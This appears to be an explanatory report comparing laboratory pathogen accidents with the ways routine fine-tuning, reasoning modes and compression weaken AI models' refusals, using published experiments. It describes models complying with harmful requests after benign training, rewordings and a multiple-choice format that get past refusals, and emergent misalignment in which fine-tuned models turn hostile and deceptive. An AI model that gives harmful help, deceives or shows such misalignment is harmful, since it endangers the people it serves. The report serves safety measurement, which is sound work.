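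Neither review counts deliberate attacks. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, put accidents and attacks in one list, restricted to pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. Of their 71 events, 65 are accidents or lapses in safety and six are intentional:

- the alleged use of cholera by South Africa's military in the late 1970s
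- the use of anthrax and other agents by the Rhodesian government in the same years
- alleged weapons tests on people in Iraq in the 1980s
- a failed anthrax attack on Tokyo in 1993 by the cult Aum Shinrikyo
- alleged weapons tests on prisoners in North Korea from the 2000s onwards
- the anthrax letters sent through the US post in 2001

Accidents make up 92% of Manheim and Lewis's list, though three of them are cases of missing specimens that could have been stolen. The share also depends on which incidents they included. They left out many routine laboratory infections, and including these would have raised it. They also left out a 1984 attack in which followers of the Rajneesh movement infected 751 people with *Salmonella*, because the bacterium has little potential as a weapon of war.

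### Accidents that nobody reports or notices

Laboratory workers have reasons not to report accidents. Manheim and Lewis point out that the person who reports an accident may be blamed for it even after following every precaution, that the laboratory may lose funding, and that its government may be embarrassed. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* provides a rare measurement of underreporting. Researchers at Brazil's Oswaldo Cruz Foundation asked staff about their accidents, compared the answers with official reports, and found that 13 of 29 accidents (44.8%) had gone unreported. The sample is small and includes falls and burns as well as bites and contaminated needles.

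Which accidents become public depends heavily on who looks for them. An earlier review of the medical literature found only three of the 71 events that Manheim and Lewis list. Of those 71, 28 date from 2003 to 2006. Accidents may have increased in those years because biodefence research grew quickly after 2001, but a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, also used freedom-of-information requests to seek universities' records for the same period. Most of the universities never supplied them. Manheim and Lewis think their list severely understates the number of accidents, especially outside the United States.

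Workers cannot report an exposure they did not notice. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine confirmed infections. In four cases the laboratory recognised the exposure when it happened, and in the other five it inferred the exposure after the worker fell ill. Most of the nine workers had years of experience, a high level of education or both, so inexperience does not explain the failures.

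Unnoticed exposures that cause no illness do not appear in accident records, but their number can be roughly estimated. Canadian laboratories reported 668 exposed people in the same period. Five of these exposures were discovered because the person fell ill. Of the other 663 people, 4 (0.6%) developed a confirmed infection. If unnoticed exposures are equally likely to cause infection, those five infections imply about 830 exposed people, most of them uncounted. The true figure could be well below that, because people who do not know they were exposed cannot take preventive drugs and so may fall ill more often. The estimate is based on only nine infections and gives little more than an order of magnitude, but it suggests that official totals could miss as many exposures as they include.

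Later data are consistent with this. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024. The route of exposure was unknown for 30.6% of those with a suspected or confirmed infection or new antibodies, compared with 9.9% of the rest.

Even a careful investigation may not find the moment when something went wrong. Bang and colleagues studied the case of a researcher who had injected a mouse with Zika virus while wearing gloves, a mask and a laboratory coat, but no goggles. He had completed safety training and recalled no splash. A week later he had chills and joint pain, and genetic sequencing showed a 99.27% match between his virus and a strain from the laboratory. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after working one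 floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and how it reached her is still not known for certain.

A whole outbreak could go unrecognised in the same way. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) simulated the escape of a new influenza strain from a laboratory in the Netherlands through one infected worker, in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Up to 5% of escapes went undetected when health officials had a 60% chance of identifying each infected close contact, and up to 15% when the chance was 40%. In these cases, someone outside the laboratory's circle would fall ill and nobody would connect the illness with the laboratory.

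### Rates without denominators

Accident counts measure risk only when divided by the amount of work that could have gone wrong, which hardly anyone records. Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of 110, 69 and 43 for the world's level 4 laboratories.

Where official incident rates can be calculated, they cover laboratories and incidents too different to compare countries. Canada had 67.5 confirmed exposure incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, about a fifth of the US rate of about 360 release reports per 1,000 registered organisations. The US figure covers only organisations that work with select agents, and it includes releases that exposed nobody. Most Canadian licences are for risk group 2, and the Canadian figure leaves out incidents without a confirmed exposure.

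Experiments can supply a better denominator for error rates. Garbuglia and colleagues cite studies that used fluorescent tracers to reveal small errors in handling liquids. The people in these studies made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending on their experience. At those rates, someone who performs 200 steps a day would make between one error a week and five a day. Very few such errors would appear in an accident report, because nearly all are harmless.

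### Reading a year without thefts

The absence of thefts in the US figures is also hard to interpret. The FBI checks people against a list of legal bars before they may handle a select agent. In 2024 it found 18 people who were barred. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had been the subject of a mental health ruling by a court or other authority. None of these grounds shows that a person wanted to steal a pathogen. But people with such plans may never have applied, and guards, locks and inventories may have deterred others.

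Zero is the number of thefts under tight security, so it does not show how many people would steal a pathogen if they could. Safety rules also reduce accidents, which makes comparing zero thefts with 273 releases partly a comparison of two sets of controls.

Chance and concealment add to the uncertainty. If thefts happened at random and averaged three a year, about one year in 20 would have none. An authorised worker could also take a trace of a living culture and grow more elsewhere, and the inventory would still appear complete.

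### Safeguards that people changed or neglected

In the cases below, people removed a safeguard, let one deteriorate, wrongly believed that one had worked, or changed the pathogen itself. Needle-stick statistics have limited relevance to careless modification, because a worker whose hand slips has not altered any safeguard.

In 1979, staff at a Soviet plant in Sverdlovsk were processing anthrax for use in missiles. They took out a filter for cleaning and, because of a miscommunication, did not replace it correctly. Anthrax escaped, and Manheim and Lewis put the number of deaths at more than 100. Removing the filter was ordinary maintenance, and better communication might have caught the mistake. The case shows that a programme's purpose is a poor guide to the cause of an accident, since the plant existed to make illegal weapons but nobody meant to release anthrax on the people living nearby.

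At Pirbright in southern England, the fault developed slowly, in ageing pipes that nobody properly inspected or maintained. The pipes carried liquid waste from one of two laboratories there that worked with foot-and-mouth disease virus, which infects livestock. The laboratory treated the waste with citric acid, but this did not disinfect it completely, so it still needed the strictest containment on its way to a final treatment stage. In 2007 the virus reached nearby farms, and an independent review found that the pipes had very likely leaked. Officials slaughtered herds at four sites, and restrictions on British meat exports lasted for months.

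Blacksell and colleagues review 16 escapes and classify only Pirbright as an engineering failure. They attribute ten to procedural error and give no cause for the other five. But all pipes age, and the failure at Pirbright was poor maintenance. The damaged pipes were a latent condition, in place before the virus entered them. The people responsible may have made a mistake about the danger or violated a maintenance rule, depending on what they knew.

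Two anthrax accidents in the United States involved people who handled live bacteria as though they were dead. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Georgia failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly, and live bacteria escaped primary containment. The following spring Dugway Proving Ground, a military site in Utah, turned out to have shipped live anthrax after incomplete inactivation. Nobody fell ill in either case. In 2012 a British government laboratory had also posted live anthrax by accident. These seem to be mistakes rather than slips, since a sample looks much the same whether or not the treatment has worked.

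The same mistake can arise from contamination. In 2003 a student in Singapore caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in a laboratory where the SARS virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus. In 2014 a CDC laboratory sent out a culture of a mild bird flu strain without realising that it was contaminated with H5N1, a far more dangerous strain. No one discovered the contamination until the receiving laboratory checked the culture instead of relying on the label.

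The largest accident in the review by Blacksell and colleagues began in mid-2019, when a plant in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant in making *Brucella* vaccine. Bacteria escaped into the air and infected staff and people in the surrounding community. The city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases by 30 November 2020, according to Garbuglia and colleagues. Blacksell and colleagues record the cause simply as procedural error. Staff may have forgotten to check the date (a lapse), trusted the old disinfectant (a mistake) or ignored a rule (a violation), and the consequences would have been the same in each case.

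In a mousepox experiment in Australia, by contrast, researchers modified the virus rather than its containment. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra wanted to control pest mice with mousepox, a virus that does not infect people. They hoped to make the mice infertile by causing their immune systems to attack their own eggs. To strengthen the immune response, they gave the virus a mouse gene for interleukin-4, a signalling protein that promotes antibody production. As they reported in the *Journal of Virology* in 2001, the protein also suppressed the cells that clear the infection. The modified virus killed mice from a strain that normally resists mousepox, as well as many mice that had recently been vaccinated.

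Of these cases, this one most resembles fine-tuning, because a change made for a benign purpose altered a property nobody meant to affect. The researchers were wrong about the biology, but whether they were also careless is debatable. Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in the same journal later that year that earlier research had made the result predictable. But the team that modified the virus tested it on laboratory mice and so discovered the effect before any use in pest control. The lasting concern was that someone might apply the published method to a virus that infects people, which would be deliberate misuse of a discovery made by accident.

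### Many small accidents and a few very large ones

How dangerous a typical accident looks depends on the data source. None of the 273 US releases in 2024 made anyone ill, and Canadian laboratories rated 84% of their exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022 as negligible or minor. Merler and colleagues report that US laboratories notified the authorities of 639 releases from 2004 to 2010, which led to 11 infections and no deaths. By contrast, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues gathered 1,126 incidents from around the world for *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* and found 81 fatalities (7.2%) and 148 outbreaks of at least five cases (13.1%).

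Much of the gap probably exists because serious accidents are more likely to be published, and because many of the older published accidents happened before modern containment. Published collections therefore exaggerate the danger of the average accident, even though they miss most accidents. Official registers tend to understate that danger, because a few years of data from one country are unlikely to include the rare event that does most of the harm.

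The Lanzhou escape caused 10,528 cases, 34 times as many as the 309 laboratory infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review, which counted Lanzhou separately. Some escapes have also started chains of infection. In 2004, SARS spread from a virology institute in Beijing, causing 11 cases and killing the mother of one of the infected researchers.

The largest event on Manheim and Lewis's list is an influenza epidemic that began in 1977 and infected millions. They consider it nearly certain that human action introduced the virus, but it may have come from a vaccine trial, a laboratory accident or even a deliberate release. They list it as an accident, although it is one of the least certain entries in that category.

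Some accidents stay small only because of luck. In 2004 and 2005, a supplier sent test samples containing H2N2 influenza, which can infect people, to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 abroad. Nobody was infected, so a count of illnesses would leave the incident out, even though a single decision had sent the virus to thousands of laboratories.

Dhawan and colleagues found that deaths and outbreaks had somewhat different causes. Deaths depended mainly on the pathogen, with the odds of a fatality about 32 times as high for risk group 4. Outbreaks depended more on how and where people worked. Incomplete inactivation and leaks through wastewater or the air contributed to both. A laboratory's record on minor injuries such as needle-sticks is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid a disaster like the leak from broken pipes at Pirbright.

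Deliberate releases are rarer in the record than accidents, but they are not always smaller. The anthrax outbreak in Rhodesia infected thousands of people and killed at least 82. Its cause is disputed, although recent analyses strongly suggest it was not natural. Manheim and Lewis say that research accidents are the most common type of known event but doubt that they are the most worrying.

The only successful terrorist attack on the list is the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone posted envelopes of weaponised spores to targets including prominent US politicians. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. Investigators concluded that the sender was a government biodefence researcher who had stolen a sample from his own laboratory and grown more of it. He already had the bacteria, the training and a legitimate reason to be in the building. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money than most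 terrorist groups, had tried to mount an anthrax attack without such access and failed.

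## How often ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Researchers can fine-tune a model many times, as an ordinary developer would, and count how often its refusals weaken. They can then calculate a rate, which isn't possible with most laboratory accident records because those omit the total number of procedures. The results vary widely with the training data and also depend on the model, the length of training, chance, and who or what judges the responses.

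### The first demonstration

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two leading chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They followed Meta's official recipe for Llama and used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they could choose only the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (Qi et al., 2023) tested three kinds of training data on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to teach the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect on both models. Popular datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which are meant only to make a model more useful, also weakened both models' safety, though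 less than either set of ten examples did.

Later researchers confirmed that harmless data can weaken refusals, and found that the size of the effect is hard to predict. Results conflict even on whether longer training makes it worse. According to Fraser and colleagues, Qi's team saw harmfulness fall slightly between the first and fifth epochs, while a 2024 study by Lyu and colleagues found that it generally rose.

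### Results from 138 fine-tuned models

The experiment by Cao and colleagues, published in November 2026, covers enough models to show where the variation comes from. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models three times on each of five harmless datasets, for a total of 105 runs. They did another 15 runs the same way on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. The last 18 runs were full fine-tuning of two of the original seven models.

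Three of the datasets contain varied instructions with open-ended answers. The other two, GSM8K and the medical exam questions of MedQA, each train a single task. Among the 105 LoRA runs on the seven main models, the two types had very different effects:

| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal | Median change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 21 of 21 | +22 points |
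| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 18 of 21 | +22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | +15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 | −0.4 points |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | −0.7 points |

"Weakened" here means that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Nine of the 63 instruction runs stayed below this threshold, but they still raised harmful compliance by 2 to 10 points, so none of the 63 left refusals as strong as before. The three mathematics runs that weakened refusals all used OLMo-2-13B.

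The effect also varied by model. Gemma-3-12B crossed the threshold in only four of its nine instruction runs. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 91.7% after one run on programming instructions. In the Qwen3 family, the effect was smaller in larger models. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised harmful compliance by an average of 22 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 19 in the 14-billion one and 15 in the 32-billion one. Three models from one developer are weak evidence about the effect of size, particularly because the two smaller ones were trained partly using larger Qwen3 models. All the models tested were much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

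Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did on the same instruction datasets. Llama-3.1-8B ended between 53.5% and 84.4% after full fine-tuning, compared with 34.0% to 59.0% after LoRA. Qwen3-8B ended between 40.6% and 70.8%, compared with 23.3% to 33.7%. The mixture-of-experts model ended lower than most, between 11% and 22% after instruction training.

The random seed made a large difference to some runs. After training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests, depending only on the seed. This 26-point spread was the widest among the LoRA runs, where the median was 5 points. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly had a wider spread, from 53.5% to 84.4%. For 4 of the 40 LoRA combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the threshold and others did not. A developer who tested one run and then retrained the model with a new seed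 would need to test it again.

Small training jobs were not much safer. Cao and colleagues also tested one seed of each LoRA run partway through. Among the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise in harmful compliance was 9 points after 25 steps (200 examples), 18 points after 50 steps and 22 points at the end.

### What the 61% measures

Refusals weakened in 84 of the 138 runs, or 61%, but this figure depends on the mixture of datasets that the researchers chose. Counting LoRA and full fine-tuning together, refusals weakened in 81 of 90 instruction runs (90%) and 3 of 48 task runs (6.25%). If a fraction q of training jobs used instruction data and everything else stayed the same, the overall rate would be

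0.90q + 0.0625(1 − q)

In the experiment, the share of jobs that used instruction data (q) was 90 ÷ 138, or 65%, which gives a rate of 61%. If only a fifth of the jobs had used instruction data, the rate would be 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23, or 23%. Nobody knows q for developers worldwide. A company that trains a customer-service assistant on past conversations is probably closer to the instruction datasets, and one that trains a model to sort invoices is closer to the exam questions.

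The threshold also affects the share, though less. With a threshold of 5 points instead of 10, 92 runs (67%) would count as weakened, and with 15 points, 71 (51%) would.

Cao and colleagues also used a single LoRA recipe, five English datasets and models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They did not try reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. A different recipe might change the results even for the datasets that look safe. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same dataset, and in all three runs it then complied with 0.3% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than before training. The difference must come from how the two teams trained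 or tested the model. Lyu and colleagues had also found that GSM8K compromised the safety of Llama-2-7b-Chat. GSM8K is therefore a lower-risk dataset, but a developer cannot assume that it is harmless.

### Repeating the same training and the same test

Fraser and colleagues examined how much a safety score varies between training runs that differ only in unimportant ways. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested 150 versions saved after one to five epochs. Harmful compliance rose substantially for every combination, and further epochs increased it or left it unchanged.

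Testing a single model five times gave different scores each time, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. The scores vary because chat models normally choose words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and higher values give unlikely words more of a chance. The fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more harmful requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while temperature made no clear difference to the Mistral models. The ranges for the Llama models overlapped, so a researcher who had trained only one of them could have concluded the opposite. A developer who tests at zero to get repeatable results but releases the model at 0.7 has not tested the behaviour that customers will see.

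Fraser and colleagues then separated the effect of the data from the effect of the training procedure. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and fine-tuned it on its own answers. This reduced the model's safety far less than fine-tuning on the datasets' original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one epoch and ended only slightly less safe than it began. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from new content or a new style in the answers rather than from the training procedure. This fits the gap that Cao and colleagues found between datasets.

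Fine-tuning can also change how harmful a model's answers are, which a compliance rate doesn't measure. Fraser and colleagues used Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how toxic a reader would find a text, to score answers to requests for hate speech. Training on Dolly increased the average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's answers. GPT-4o-mini became more likely to refuse after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, but some of its answers, including a threat to kill someone for voting, were worse than any from the original model.

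During the same experiment, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test requests asked for political persuasion. The researchers removed those requests and continued. A provider that monitors for malicious customers may therefore also hinder conscientious developers who are checking their own models.

### Models trained for a real task

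The best evidence that the problem is smaller than these experiments suggest comes from the same Canadian research council, and three of the four researchers had worked on the previous study. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that most experiments use arbitrary training settings. A real developer tries several and keeps the model that does best at its job. If arbitrary settings produce models that nobody would deploy, the safety of those models matters little in practice.

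They therefore trained four models on tasks with answers that a program could check. For each model and task they tried four LoRA settings over five epochs and selected the most accurate version. They sent it 1,840 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage it called unsafe:

| Model | Before training | School mathematics | Science questions with reasoning | True-or-false reading questions | Multiple-choice science |
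|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

Apart from one figure in the last column, the two 8-billion-parameter models ended within 3 points of where they started. They also gained useful skills, with Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics, for example, rising from 46% to 68%. Safety generally worsened in the first two epochs and improved in later ones, so a developer who trained until the model performed well would often have passed the worst point without knowing it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers.

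This raises a doubt about the results of Cao and colleagues, who stopped every run after 1,600 examples, about a fifth of one pass through GSM8K. Longer training might have restored some of the lost refusals. It did not in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, where the loss persisted or worsened through all five epochs, but their models were small and trained on general instructions.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to. All four tasks in the table call for a narrow kind of answer, and Cao and colleagues also found little damage from data of that kind. The reassuring result applies to a company that trains a model for one well-defined task, but less clearly to one that wants a more helpful general assistant, because general instructions have no answer key and so the developer has no accuracy score for choosing the best version.

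Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained on Alpaca, where the conclusion depended on what they measured. Besides measuring how often answers were unsafe, they used a second judge model to assess whether each answer fulfilled the request, whatever its content. Compliance rates were generally higher than rates of unsafe answers, because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving dangerous help. For the smallest model, unsafe answers often became rarer between the first and last epochs while compliance rose.

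The choice of test requests could also reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, the 440 requests Fraser and colleagues used, but less safe than the original on 500 requests selected for unmistakably harmful intent.

### Mistakes by automated judges

The 48.7% and 35.8% in the table are probably false alarms. Training on multiple-choice questions had left the two Qwen models unable to hold a conversation, and they often replied with a single letter even when asked for something dangerous. A reply of "C" to a request for a weapon is useless, but Llama Guard classified many such replies as unsafe.

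Judges make mistakes about ordinary answers as well, but steady mistakes do less harm to a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a judge misses a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is t, the measured rate is

t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

If m and f stay the same while the true rate changes from t₁ to t₂, the measured change is

(t₂ − t₁)(1 − m − f)

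*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, compared automated judges with three human annotators on 250 images. The judges missed 11% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. At those error rates, a true rise of 20 percentage points in unsafe images would be measured as 15.8 points (20 × (1 − 0.11 − 0.10)). If the error rates are the same before and after fine-tuning, they make a rise look smaller but cannot create one.

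A judge's errors are much worse when fine-tuning changes how often they occur. If a hypothetical judge flagged 5% of normal refusals as harmful but 40% of single-letter replies, a model that switched from refusals to single letters would appear 35 percentage points more dangerous, even if it gave no harmful answers. Fine-tuning always changes how a model writes, so a judge that was accurate on the original model may not be accurate on the new one.

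Some precautions take little effort. Cao and colleagues, for example, gave their judges a separate label for incoherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model, and treating safety scores with suspicion when perplexity is high. They also suggest rewriting the test to match the model's job. A model that answers only in letters can still be dangerous if the harmful request is a multiple-choice question, and they cite research in which this format got past models' refusals.

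### Fine-tuned models that people have published

Researchers pick the datasets used in experiments, so an audit of models that other people have already fine-tuned is a useful check. Han and Takahashi (2026) carried out a small audit of this kind for Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They started with about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, all derived from four small open-weight models. They filtered these by keyword and by how well their makers had documented them, then chose a varied handful by hand. The final comparison covers eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B.

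Three judge models voted on whether each answer gave harmful help. Safety scores in the Llama group were on average 4.9 points lower than those of Meta's own chat version. The Qwen group scored on average 0.7 points higher than the original. Individual models in both groups varied widely. One Llama derivative lost 14.2 points and another gained 6.2, while the Qwen group ranged from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 18.5.

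The Llama average also includes a model that nobody had fine-tuned, Meta's base model, which scored 17.5 points lower than the chat version because it had never received chat training. Without it, the other seven models lost an average of 3.1 points. Most of that loss comes from the one model that lost 14.2 points, and the other six lost an average of 1.3.

Han and Takahashi also deliberately included models whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data, so not every change in the sample was careless. The Llama version with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points. Either the removal had little effect or the test could barely detect it, and both possibilities make an average difference of 3 points hard to interpret.

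A model's safety score can rise because the model has become more reluctant in general. The Qwen derivative trained to call software functions gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 points on a separate measure of how readily it accepted harmless requests. All four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests than the original did, so an unchanged average safety score does not mean that fine-tuning had no effect on their refusals.

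Excluding Meta's base model, 2 of the other 11 models lost at least 10 points of safety. This is far below the 61% in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, but the comparison is loose because the tests differ, the models are much smaller, and Han and Takahashi selected well-documented models, whose makers may have been more careful than most. Eleven models are too few to establish a rate for the many thousands that people have published, but they show that real derivatives can lose a lot of safety, lose almost none, or become overcautious.

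### Reasoning, compression and other routine changes

Developers often train a model to reason at length before it answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that this training weakened refusals in several small open-weight models, even though time to reason might help a model recognise a dangerous request.

Their cleanest comparison involved no training at all. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off while the weights stay the same. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes they tested:

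- 0.6 billion parameters: 47.1% to 52.8%
- 1.7 billion: 31.7% to 40.8%
- 4 billion: 16.4% to 18.9%
- 8 billion: 18.3% to 20.0%

The last increase was too small to rule out chance. When the researchers also counted harmful content in the visible reasoning, the rates rose by 5 to 13 points at every size. Users can read that reasoning in an open-weight model, so they may see harmful content even if the model refuses at the end. Switching on a feature to get better answers can therefore be a careless modification, even though it doesn't change the model.

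The effect of reasoning training is harder to isolate. Latif and colleagues compared two branches of OLMo 3, one trained as an ordinary assistant and the other to reason. On SORRY-Bench, the finished assistant gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of requests and the reasoning model to 7.6%, but the branches had different training data and goals, so reasoning may not be the cause. On a second test, AILuminate, the ordinary assistant's rate of unsafe answers rose from 4.8% after its first stage of instruction training to 9.8% by the end of its developers' training, which suggests that alignment itself can weaken a model's safety before any customer modifies it.

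Fine-tuning can also make a reasoning model almost stop reasoning, as happened when Cao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on their instruction datasets. They left the model out of their main results because its answers before and after training were not comparable. It had already complied with 44% of the harmful requests before training.

Latif and colleagues also reworded harmful requests in 20 styles without changing the intent. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the plainly worded requests but 91.5% of those in the most effective style. Developers who test a modified model only with plainly worded requests are therefore likely to underestimate what a persistent user could get from it.

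There is less evidence on compression, which stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 that suggest models are more vulnerable when compressed to 2 bits per weight than to 4 or 8. Connecting a model to a library of documents can also alter its safety, even though the weights don't change, according to research that Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite.

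### Models that handle images and sound

Safety training for an image generator usually aims to stop it from producing content such as nudity or violence. Alam and colleagues took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that researchers had made safer by 11 methods and fine-tuned them on harmless captioned photographs. They give the example of a company that has removed nudity from a model and later trains it on pictures of classical sculpture.

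After full fine-tuning, the 11 methods scored between 0.149 and 0.980 on a robustness scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. With LoRA, six methods scored higher than they did after full fine-tuning, four scored lower and one scored the same. Training on captions in languages other than English often led to lower scores. One method fell from 0.684 with English captions to 0.227 with Arabic ones.

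These scores are useful for ranking the methods but not for judging how much harm returned. Alam and colleagues calculate the score from the change in harmfulness, Δ, as

1 ÷ (1 + e^Δ)

When nothing changes, Δ is 0 and the score is 0.5, yet the paper treats scores close to 1 as a sign of stability. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that 30% of the protection has been lost.

The image-quality measurements are easier to interpret. After fine-tuning, the pictures looked more realistic for all 11 methods and matched their captions at least as well as before, so a developer who checked only image quality would have seen only improvement.

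The most dramatic figure for harmless data comes from models that process speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports that harmful compliance rose from single digits to as much as 87.12% across tests of three models. The researchers filtered the harmless recordings by their proximity to harmful material instead of taking an ordinary sample, so the figure shows how bad an unlucky choice of harmless data can be but is weak evidence about a typical choice.

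### Damage that goes beyond refusals

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations that didn't involve programming. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". It differs from a weakened refusal because it can occur when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

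The code used as training data in that experiment contained security flaws, so the data were not harmless. But a developer could easily train on similar code by accident. A company that trains a model on its own old software may not know how many flaws the code contains, and a screen for violent or hateful text would not find them.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, produced a similar effect in Gemma3-4B, which accepts pictures and text. They trained it on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist stereotypes. They then asked it unrelated questions and used a judge model to score the worst of three answers from 0 (no sign of misalignment) to 100. In their standard set-up, the average score was 70.7 for questions about ordinary pictures and 41.2 for text-only questions.

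The gap was even wider when they trained fewer parameters, using LoRA at rank 8. The text-only score was just 1.2, close to the original model's, but questions with pictures still revealed serious misalignment. A developer who re-tested that model with only written questions would have passed it.

Gulati and Raval also mixed the harmful examples with harmless ones, and misalignment rose sharply even when only a tenth of the data was harmful. This is worrying for companies that collect training data from customers or the web and check only a sample of it.

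It is less certain how often emergent misalignment would occur in practice. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only 2 of 12 open models developed it consistently, and Gulati and Raval tested a single model on data they had designed to be racist. But the effects of well-intentioned changes can spread in a similar way. Gulati and Raval cite a 2025 study in which researchers used unlearning, a technique often meant to improve safety, to remove one narrow concept from models, which then became misaligned in unrelated areas.

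## Why refusals weaken and how to preserve them in training

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on ordinary instructions and answers weakened its refusals, even though the data contained no harmful requests and so never directly taught the model to comply with one. They suggested two explanations. The model might forget its safety training, as neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, or training it to be more helpful might conflict with its training to be harmless. The right repair depends on the cause, because a model that can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones needs only to start refusing again, while one that can't has to relearn the difference.

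### The first words of an answer

A chat model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of each token depends on the request and on everything the model has written so far, so the probability of a whole answer y to a request x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The first few tokens of a model's answer determine much of what follows. An answer that starts with "I can't" will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "1." as a list. A model can therefore learn to refuse largely by learning how to start its answer. Cao and colleagues cite several studies, including Qi and colleagues (2025), that describe alignment as mostly a matter of style and opening words.

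Almost every answer in an instruction dataset like Alpaca starts by doing what the user asked, so fine-tuning on it makes helpful openings more likely. The same weights also produce the first token of the answer to a harmful request, so fine-tuning can make the model more likely to start complying with those requests too.

A modest shift may be enough. Suppose that only two openings are possible, a refusal and a compliant one, and let m be the refusal's lead in the model's raw scores. The probability of a refusal is then 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ):

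- m = 2: 88%
- m = −1: 27%

These values of m are invented, but they show how refusals can collapse even if the score for refusing doesn't fall, because the score for a compliant opening overtakes it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, where they compared a model before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. After fine-tuning, the score for refusing still rose through the later layers, but the score for complying rose earlier and ended higher.

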